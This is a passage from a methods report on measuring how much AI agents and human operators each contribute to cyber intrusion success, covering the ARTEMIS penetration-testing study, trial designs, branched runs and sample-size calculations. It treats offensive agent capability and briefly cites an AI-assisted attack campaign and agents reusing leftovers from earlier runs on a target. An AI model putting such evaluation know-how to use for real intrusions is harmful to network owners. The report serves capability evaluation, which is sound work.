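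The comparison favours the operator on targets the agent can never solve alone. Like the equal-budget retry test, it misleads if a failed attempt alerts the defenders or if only a person can recognise a real success.

The cost comparison also depends on how long the operator works. If five minutes of attention ($5) raised the success rate to 0.60, the team would cost $25 per success, the same as the agent alone. If the operator took less time at the same success rate, adding the operator would cost less per success than running the agent on more targets. In the sequence Anthropic described from the GTG-1002 campaign, the person spent two to ten minutes, a range that includes this five-minute threshold.

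Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that the number of tokens a group can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to break into networks. AISI's finding that agents got further with more computation offers some support, but its ranges had no active defenders. Where defenders lock out attackers after failed attempts, more tokens may not substitute for a person who knows when to hold back.

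### The ARTEMIS study

Lin and colleagues ran the most realistic published comparison of costs, in which ten security professionals and several agents tested a live university network of about 8,000 machines. In their own agent, ARTEMIS, a supervisor directs a changing group of sub-agents, and a module checks findings before submission. The researchers scored each valid finding by its technical difficulty and severity.

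One version of ARTEMIS placed second overall, behind one of the professionals, and 9 of its 11 submitted findings (82%) were valid. It used several models and cost $59 an hour, against $60 for a professional. Another version, which ran on GPT-5 alone, cost $18 an hour, but it placed seventh and had only 55% of its submissions accepted. In the study's summary, the $18 figure appears shortly after the second-place result, although they belong to different versions.

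Including the cost of checking the findings narrows the difference further. The table assumes that each professional worked ten hours at $60 an hour. It spreads the agents' costs evenly over their 16-hour runs and counts only the ten hours that the researchers scored. The last column adds a hypothetical hour of a professional's time to check each submission.

| | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | With checking |
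|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 of 11 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | $66 | $139 |
| Ten professionals | 69 of 71 | $87 | $149 |

The cheaper version's advantage mostly disappears because someone has to check five false findings to get six real ones. If checking took ten minutes, the agents would keep more of their advantage. The table also counts all valid findings equally, though some were much more serious, and uses a typical salary instead of the $2,000 each participant received.

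The agents' hourly costs also leave out supervision. A researcher watched every agent session and could stop it at any time, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. At $60 an hour, one watcher would raise the cost of the cheaper version from $18 to $78 an hour. The watchers were there for safety and gave no direction, so their time doesn't measure an operator's contribution. However, a company testing its own live network might want the same precaution.

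The study can't show whether a professional working with ARTEMIS would have found more flaws, or found them at lower cost, because it didn't test the two together. In the closest test, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, which suggests that a person who knew where to look could have helped. But the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the hints, and an operator on an unfamiliar network wouldn't have that knowledge.

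The IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so lockouts could not cut short attempts by either the professionals or the agents. If the agents' activity was easier to detect, their cost per finding would rise more than the professionals' on a network where staff blocked such actions.

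## Assigning people, agents and targets to conditions

Even a trial that covers all four conditions can give a wrong answer if the better operators or the easier targets end up in one of them. Evaluators can assign each person to only one condition (a between-subject design) or to several (a within-subject design).

### One condition per person, or several

RAND's chatbot trial was between-subject. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) used the same design for software. All the developers received training on AI tools, then were randomly assigned to do the same coding task with or without the tools. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025) explains that one person could not do such a task both ways because what they learned the first time would help them the second time.

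In a between-subject design, chance may put the more skilled people in one condition and distort the measured uplift. Suppose that, working alone, two operators have a success rate of 0.05 and two have a rate of 0.35, and that the agent raises everyone's rate by 0.40. There are six ways to choose which two operators get the agent. Four of these put one stronger and one weaker operator in each condition, and the measured uplift is 0.40. If both stronger operators get the agent, the measured uplift is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, and if both weaker ones do, it is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

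In a within-subject design, all four operators work in both conditions. Subtracting each person's result in one condition from their result in the other cancels out their skill, so everyone shows a gain of 0.40, apart from luck in individual runs. The subtraction does not remove differences in how much people gain from the agent.

A between-subject trial can reduce the problem by stratifying, which means sorting people into groups of similar skill and randomising within each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stratifying in trials with fewer than 500 people, after measuring their expertise and their experience with AI. It also recommends an objective performance test before assignment.

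### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how to randomise each person's tasks between conditions. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so access to AI could not influence how they had defined the tasks. The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save 24% of their time.

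The forecasts also served as a measure of task difficulty. Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in that condition, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the difference to 19%. An evaluator of intrusions could similarly adjust for each target's agent-alone success rate, though some targets that are hard for an agent are easy for a person.

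METR (2026) describes a second trial with this design, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how much AI helped.

If the evaluator chooses the targets, participants cannot hold any back, but people can still refuse to take part or give up early when they have to work alone. *Principles and Guidelines* advises analysing people by the condition they were assigned to, regardless of what they did. An abandoned target would then count as a failure. This keeps the groups comparable, but it exaggerates the uplift if people give up because they are annoyed at losing the agent.

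METR is considering a between-subject design, in which each developer would use AI for either every task or none. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

### What people carry from one condition to the next

An operator who has solved a target cannot attempt it again as if it were new, so a within-subject trial needs different targets for each condition. Operators also learn general skills that carry over to new targets. Tang and colleagues found that some complete beginners used AI to learn during the contest, and the "onboarding" that Aguirre and colleagues describe could also help a novice who later works without AI. Fatigue, however, makes later performance worse.

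Evaluators usually control for order by having half the operators work alone first and the other half work with the agent first. In the running example, this corrects for the operators' practice but not for what they learn from the agent.

| What carries over | Human alone | Team | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Practice adds 0.06 to everyone's second session | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
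| Using the agent adds 0.10 to later work alone | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Practice raises both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the measured uplift. Learning from the agent raises only the human-alone average, because it helps only people who used the agent before working alone. Having everyone work alone first would prevent that, but practice would then raise only the team average, and the measured uplift in the second row would be 0.46.

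The evaluator can check for carry-over by analysing the first sessions separately, since nobody has used the agent before then. This leaves out half the data and turns the trial into a between-subject one, so a small difference between this analysis and the full one could be due to chance.

Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers got better at using AI during the trial. The slowdown was similar when the analysis left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did. However, the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, and may have saved some for when they had more energy. In an intrusion trial, the evaluator should fix the order.

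### A Latin-square plan

A Latin square is a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column. The plan below combines two of these squares for 24 operators and two sets of six targets.

| Operators | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Human alone, set A | Team, set B |
| 7–12 | Team, set A | Human alone, set B |
| 13–18 | Human alone, set B | Team, set A |
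| 19–24 | Team, set B | Human alone, set A |

The evaluator assigns operators to rows at random. Each operator attempts all 12 targets once, half alone and half with the agent, which gives 144 runs in each condition. Twelve operators attempt each target alone and another twelve attempt it with the agent, so if set B is easier, it helps both conditions equally. With only the first and last rows, every operator would work alone on set A and with the agent on set B, and the evaluator could not separate the agent's effect from the difference between the sets.

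The sets should still be similar in difficulty, because the agent may add less on easy targets that people already solve. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared two AI coding tools by having each participant do the same type of task with both. But if targets are very similar, solving one may reveal how to solve another. Pilot runs can help the evaluator find targets that are equally hard for different reasons.

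The plan also lets information leak between people. Operators 13 to 24 attempt set A after the first twelve have finished it, so they could hear about it beforehand. Giving each person a different flag stops them from copying answers but not from sharing methods. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the 16 practitioner interviews that *Principles and Guidelines* cites, and some of those practitioners suggested keeping groups apart through separate schedules or recruiting from different places. Operators also know how to use the agent from their other session, so the evaluator has to block access to it when they work alone. In METR's first trial, reviewers found AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that did not allow it.

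### Runs without an operator

The agent-alone condition can be run outside the square because a fresh copy of the agent, with no notes or memory files from earlier runs, can attempt all 12 targets as often as the budget allows. Twenty runs on each target would give 240 in total. Conventional tooling can also be run outside the square for the same reason. The operator's effect on the agent is the team's success rate minus the agent-alone rate on each target, averaged over the targets.

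The evaluator has to reset the target as well as the agent, because an agent can use what an earlier run left behind. This happened when Sperisen and colleagues re-tested RAND's challenges. The safest method is to give every run its own copy of the target, restored from the same saved original.

The agent may also change during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If the agent-alone runs all took place in March and the team runs in June, an update in between would look like an effect of the operator. Evaluators should use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and spread the agent-alone runs over the same weeks as the team runs.

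### Branched runs

Evaluators can use saved states to test more than a single hint. In a branched run, one copy of the saved agent and target continues with the operator, and several others continue without the operator. All the copies have the same history, so comparing their results gives an estimate of the operator's effect from that point on.

If 6 of 20 unaided copies succeed and the operator's copy succeeds, the estimate of the operator's effect is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. This is very rough, because the operator's copy might have succeeded anyway. Averaging over many saved states or giving copies of one state to several operators gives a better estimate. The evaluator can also send one operator's message to several copies, which measures the effect of that message but not of the operator's later supervision.

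*Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) describes a related plan for software. Developers first add a feature with or without AI, and the researchers then randomly assign new participants to extend the code. Only one new participant extends each piece of code, whereas branching continues the same work several times.

The result depends on when the state is saved. If software saves it just before the operator first steps in, the operator already knows the run and needs no handover, but the estimate covers only runs in which someone chose to intervene. If the evaluator branches only when the agent looks stuck, the operator will seem more useful than they are across all runs. Saving at times fixed in advance avoids this selection bias.

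Branching also helps separate the operator's rescue rate from the spoil rate. An agent's continuation is partly random, so an evaluator needs several unaided copies, rather than one, to estimate how likely the agent was to win without help. Suppose an evaluator branches 100 runs, and the totals match those in the running example.

| Unaided copies | Saved states | Expected wins without operator | Wins with operator |
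|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Half succeed | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| All succeed | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** | **60** |

The operator's 20 wins in states where every unaided copy fails are rescues, and the two losses in states where every unaided copy succeeds are spoiled runs. The other 20 states are ambiguous because the operator may have rescued two runs and spoiled none, or rescued all ten that the agent would have lost and spoiled eight of the ten it would have won.

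The operator therefore rescued between 22 and 30 of the 60 expected losses, a rate of 0.37 to 0.50, and spoiled between 2 and 10 of the 40 expected wins, a rate of 0.05 to 0.25. The two overall success rates alone would allow a rescue rate anywhere from 0.33 to 1 and a spoil rate anywhere from 0 to 1. Running more unaided copies would make it safer to say that the agent always fails from a given state, but it would not remove the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the agent's own randomness.

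### Blinding

Blinding means keeping people unaware of who is in which condition, so that their expectations don't affect the result. Operators can't be blinded to whether they are directing an agent. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that people who know they lack AI may lose heart, which inflates AI's measured effect, or try harder to prove they don't need it, which shrinks the measured effect.

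Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers have to decide whether to treat such expectations as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. For misuse, the answer may differ between the conditions. An attacker who has an agent knows it, so any extra confidence should count as part of the uplift. But an operator in a within-subject trial might be discouraged by losing the agent, which would be a distortion because an attacker who has never had one doesn't experience that loss.

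Scorers can be kept from knowing which condition produced a result. This is unnecessary when a program checks flags, but people may have to judge partial progress or whether a reported flaw is real. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the results and using scorers with no other role in the study. Scorers may still recognise an agent's writing style, so it would be better for them to examine the state of the target than a written report. Analysts can also work with conditions labelled only X and Y until they have settled on their method.

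### Operators and targets as samples

The 288 runs in the Latin-square plan are not independent, because a strong operator tends to succeed on many targets and an easy target tends to be compromised by many operators. An analysis that ignores this will usually overstate the certainty about how the agent would affect other people and other targets.

Statisticians call operators and targets crossed when each operator attempts many targets and each target faces many operators. A suitable model for the two human conditions is

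log odds of success = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × agent + *u* + *v* + (*w* + *z*) × agent

Here "agent" is 1 in team runs and 0 otherwise. For each operator, *u* is skill and *w* is the extra gain from the agent. For each target, *v* is easiness and *z* is the extra gain from using the agent on it. The model treats all four as random draws from wider populations of operators and targets.

The gains from AI can vary a lot. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates that AI sped up work by 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with 6% overall. Suppose an agent adds 0.80 to the probability of success on half of all targets and nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.40, but with 12 randomly chosen targets the estimate has a standard error of 0.40/√12, or about 0.12. Recruiting more operators to attempt the same 12 targets would not reduce that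 error.

Becker and colleagues did not choose their developers at random, and they randomised tasks, not people, so their main analysis does not treat the developers as a sample or group the tasks by developer. As a check, they used a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data to see how much the result changes. Redrawing developers and then tasks within each developer gave somewhat wider confidence intervals. The main analysis is reasonable for describing the people who took part, but a claim about operators in general needs the wider intervals. In an intrusion trial, the bootstrap would also have to redraw the targets, because operators share them.

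Neither method corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Trials often use students or professionals in place of real attackers, and Paskov and colleagues warn that these participants have different motives and constraints. A model with random operator effects accounts for chance variation in which students signed up, but not for the difference between students and real attackers.

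## Sample sizes needed to detect an interaction

In the running example, the operator raises the success rate by 0.20 with the agent and by 0.15 with conventional tooling, so the interaction on the difference scale is 0.05. A trial sized to detect the uplift of 0.40 would almost certainly miss this interaction.

### Variance and power

A run that succeeds with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The interaction, T − H − A + N, combines four such averages. Variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities themselves are subtracted, so with *n* runs per cell

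variance = [T(1 − T) + H(1 − H) + A(1 − A) + N(1 − N)] / *n* = (0.24 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.0475) / *n* = 0.6875 / *n*

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

Power is the probability that a trial finds a statistically significant result when the effect is real. At the usual 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors further out, at 2.8. Solving for *n* gives

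*n* = 7.85 × (sum of the variances) / effect²

| Quantity | Size | Sum of variances | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Operator's effect on the agent | 0.20 | 0.48 | 95 |
| Interaction | 0.05 | 0.69 | 2,160 |
| Operator's Shapley value | 0.175 | 0.17 | 45 |
| Agent's Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.17 | 10 |

Detecting the interaction takes about 110 times as many runs per cell as detecting uplift, mostly because the interaction is so much smaller. Its variance is only 1.7 times that of uplift, but it is one-eighth the size, which multiplies the required sample by 64, the square of 8. The Shapley value uses the same four cells but averages the operator's two effects instead of subtracting one from the other. Averaging gives it a quarter of the interaction's variance, and it is also 3.5 times as large.

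A trial with 45 runs per cell can therefore show that the operator deserves some credit, but it can't reliably show that the agent deserves more than the operator. The difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between their solo success rates, which is 0.20, and detecting it takes about 80 runs in each of the two solo cells. The formula is approximate, and an exact test would need somewhat more runs where the table gives 10 or 20.

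Harm from the operator is hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose the agent's success rate is 0.90 alone and 0.85 with the operator, and the other two rates stay the same. The interaction is then −0.20, and detecting it would take about 84 runs per cell. Detecting the 0.05 drop in the agent's success rate would take about 680 runs per cell.

### The sixteen-times rule

The statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). In a balanced experiment, the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it with the same power takes a sample 4², or 16, times as large.

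The factor depends on that assumption about size, as Gelman shows with examples in a 2023 follow-up with the same title. If a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, the interaction is half the main effect, as the rule assumes. If it adds 30 and 10, the interaction is as large as the main effect and needs four times the sample. If it adds 40 and 0, the interaction and the main effect need the same sample size. In the running example, the operator's main effect is 3.5 times the interaction, so the factor is 4 × 3.5², or 49.

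A trial planned around a main effect can still produce a significant interaction by chance, and the estimate will then be badly wrong. Gelman calculates that a trial with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for an interaction half the size, and that the significant estimates average more than three times the true value. The running example, with 45 runs per cell, has even less power to detect the interaction, about 7%. An estimate has to reach 0.24 to be significant, nearly five times the true value, and about one in eight significant estimates has the wrong sign.

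Researchers sometimes skip the interaction test and infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another isn't. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this among the reasons that so many underpowered studies seem to find interactions. With 95 runs per cell in the running example, exactly one of the operator's two effects would be significant in about a quarter of trials. In two-thirds of those, it would be the effect on the tooling, because near-zero success rates vary less. The evaluator would then conclude that the operator helps the tooling but not the agent, although the operator helps the agent more.

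### Placing people only where they are needed

Software can repeat the agent-alone and tooling runs until their variances are negligible. Only H(1 − H) and T(1 − T) then remain in the formula, which reduces the sum from 0.69 to 0.40.

| Quantity | Runs per human condition, equal cells | With the other two cells measured exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 20 | 20 |
| Operator's effect on the agent | 95 | 48 |
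| Operator's Shapley value | 45 | 26 |
| Interaction | 2,160 | 1,260 |

Suppose an evaluator recruits 157 people, as many as in RAND's trial, for one run each. If the evaluator spreads them over all four cells, with some only watching an agent or a scanner, each cell gets about 39 people. With the running example's rates, the smallest interaction this trial could detect with 80% power is 0.37. If the evaluator instead puts 78 people in each of the two human conditions and fills the other cells with thousands of software runs, the smallest detectable interaction is about 0.20. Doubling the number of people per condition would alone lower it from 0.37 to 0.26, and the extra agent and tooling runs lower it further to 0.20.

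At the cost Sperisen and colleagues reported, running agents through RAND's challenges a hundred times would come to less than $2,000, so the number of human participants remains the limit on sample size. Among the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each human condition, the smallest detectable interaction is 0.24, nearly five times the interaction in the running example.

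### Many runs on few targets

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between targets. With *m* runs on each target, the variance of an average success rate increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

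For example, 20 agent-alone runs on each of 12 targets make 240 runs. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 240 runs provide about as much information about targets in general as 23 runs on 23 different targets. Even unlimited runs on the same 12 targets would be equivalent to only 24 runs on different targets, a limit given by the number of targets divided by *ρ*.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. They calculate that spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 would reduce the standard error by 68%. That figure assumes a correlation of about 0.83, which is higher than any they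 measured on GAIA. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction would still be 65%.

Ignoring a much weaker correlation can also change a conclusion. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored notes, used 360 runs, ten on each of 36 facts. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077, but it produced a design effect of 1.69. One comparison looked barely significant when the analysis treated the runs as independent, but correcting for the correlation widened its interval to include zero. The correction also raised the sample needed for 80% power from 97 to 164 runs per group.

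Evaluators should measure the correlation, because it is sometimes absent where they expect it. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), a programming benchmark, share 11 game environments, but success rates on tasks from the same environment were uncorrelated (design effect 1.00). Results for targets on one simulated network might also be uncorrelated, or the targets might all depend on the same weakness.

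The number of targets limits how precisely a trial can estimate the interaction, as it does for uplift. If the interaction varies between targets with a standard deviation of 0.30, the smallest interaction a trial with 12 targets can detect is 0.24, however many people take part. More agent-alone runs don't lower this limit either. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* explains, repeated attempts can remove nearly all the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark but none of the uncertainty about tasks outside it.

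Repeating evaluations can also cost a lot of money and add little statistical power. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how scores changed as models revised agent software in 27 separate lineages. Evaluating every version nine more times would have cost about $145,000. Even unlimited repeats might have lowered the smallest detectable change only from 6.4 points to 5.9, because the lineages differed so much. Under a different assumption about the noise in each evaluation, unlimited repeats would have lowered it to 2.1 points, so a small pilot to measure that noise would be worth running first.

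### Floor effects in a biology laboratory

Success rates near zero can leave a trial underpowered even when its planned sample seemed large enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks. From pilot simulations, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete it, and calculated that 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect the difference.

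Five of 76 people (6.6%) completed the task with the internet alone, and 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed it with the models. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

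The result is more informative on the difference scale. An approximate 95% interval for the uplift runs from −10 to +7 percentage points, so the planned gain of nearly 22 points is very implausible for novices like these. A floor effect hides relative gains more than absolute ones because success rates near zero have small variances.

The same problem can affect intrusion trials, as it did on RAND's harder attack chains. Running the agent alone can identify targets of medium difficulty for the agent, but only a pilot with people can show which targets are too hard for people. Even after running pilots, Hong and colleagues overestimated how many people would finish.

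### Partial credit

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also counted partial progress. They divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. The exception was the final step of a task, so the models may have helped people progress without helping them finish. They estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further.

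Giving partial credit for the three stages in the running example (entry, movement and objective) unexpectedly removes the interaction. If each stage is worth a third of a point, the average scores are 0.27 for the tooling, 0.32 for the human, 0.73 for the agent and 0.78 for the team, so the operator adds 0.05 with or without the agent.

| Quantity | Runs per cell, full success only | Runs per cell, partial credit |
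|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 20 | 9 |
| Operator's effect on the agent | 95 | 450 |

Partial credit makes uplift easier to detect because the agent contributes at the early stages, but it makes the operator's contribution much harder to detect because the operator helps only at the last stage, which earns a third of the credit for a full success. An evaluator who adopts partial credit after seeing few successes could therefore favour the agent unintentionally.

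### Bayesian pooling

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. The model allowed each task its own effect but pulled the estimates towards a common average. It estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the three-task sequence. Confirming an effect of 1.32 from a base success rate of 6.6% would take about 2,500 people in each group.

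Pooling narrows the uncertainty by assuming that the tasks have something in common. The researchers chose the model after seeing the data. Other versions gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks. The assumption would be doubtful for intrusion targets if operators rescue agents on some and make them fail on others.

A Bayesian analysis can also limit the exaggeration in small trials. If the evaluator starts out 95% sure that the interaction is between −0.20 and 0.20, and a trial with 45 runs per cell gives an estimate of 0.24, the updated estimate is about 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. This is much closer to the true 0.05. The drawback is that the analysis would also shrink the estimate of a large interaction, turning 0.30 into 0.12 even if 0.30 were correct.

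### Showing that an interaction is small

A trial that finds no significant interaction may be too small to detect one. With 39 runs per cell and an estimated interaction of 0.05, the 95% interval is −0.21 to 0.31, so the operator could be adding far less to the agent than to the tooling, or far more.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the models' effect on one task, cell culture, depended on participants' earlier experience with biology or with language models, and found no significant interaction. But experience may well have mattered, because if they had split the participants into two equal groups by experience, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference in uplift of about 44 points or more.

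One remedy is to publish the smallest effect the design could detect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does this for each model it tests. For one model, a change of wording appeared to add 27.6 points, but the smallest detectable effect was 34.9, so the paper concludes that the data can neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size.

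To show that an interaction is negligible, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as 0.10 in either direction, before the trial and concludes that the interaction is negligible only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside that margin. The table shows the runs per cell needed for 80% power if the other three rates match the running example.

| Margin | True interaction | Runs per cell |
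|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 0 | 600 |
| ±0.10 | 0.05 | 1,700 |
| ±0.05 | 0 | 2,400 |

A wide margin needs fewer runs but may include interactions that matter. If an organisation would assign its operators differently because of an extra 5 successes in 100 runs, a margin of 0.10 is too wide.

Researchers can easily underestimate the sample size they need. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with margins of 5 points, comparing agents from 288 pairs of saved states. An earlier draft put the smallest detectable effect at 4 to 5 points, but the corrected figure is 8 to 10. Testing against those margins would require about 1,500 effectively independent pairs, and the design provides 400 to 550. The paper therefore says the experiment has enough power to determine the direction of its main effects, but not to test whether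 they fall within the margins.
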